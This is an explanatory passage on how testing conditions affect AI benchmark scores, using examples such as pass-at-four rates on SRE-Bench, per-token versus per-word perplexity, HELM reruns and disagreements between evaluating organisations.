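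Evaluators can show how much a test condition affects a score by reporting the score under two conditions. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does, OpenAI reported that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Allowing four attempts raises Astra's score by 11 points and Sol's by 13, so Astra's lead only narrows from 32.1 to 30.5 points. Readers need to know the number of attempts to interpret Astra's success rate, but here it has little effect on the comparison between the models.

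Occasionally, stating the condition is enough because a formula connects the two quantities. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. In an example from Batzner and colleagues, one program gave Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 and another gave it 8.79. Both programs found the same total prediction error, but the first divided it by the number of tokens and the second by the number of words:

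perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^(tokens / words)

The two results imply about 1.28 tokens per word. Since 5.47 to the power of 1.28 is about 8.8, a reader can convert one score into the other, as with the rod's length at two temperatures.

Two evaluators can follow the same published recipe and still measure different things. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks on three models using the recipes of HELM, a public evaluation project, and compared their results with HELM's reply by reply. On one benchmark, the same recipe selected different examples because the order of rows in the data had changed. On another, HELM's replies from one model, Pythia, were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real replies with low scores. They could find these faults because HELM had published its replies as well as its scores.

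When two organisations have tested the same model on the same benchmark, Evaluation Cards flags scores that differ by more than 5% and lists the settings that differ. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one organisation. Among 181 groups of results from several organisations, 94 exceeded the threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for sampling error.

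One STREAM criterion concerns the experiments themselves and is whether a report includes results under alternative testing conditions. The cost of meeting it varies by test. A pilot study like Messing's costs less than a dollar, but repeating 100 hacking tasks at AISI's 50-million-token limit with a second harness would cost about $1,000.
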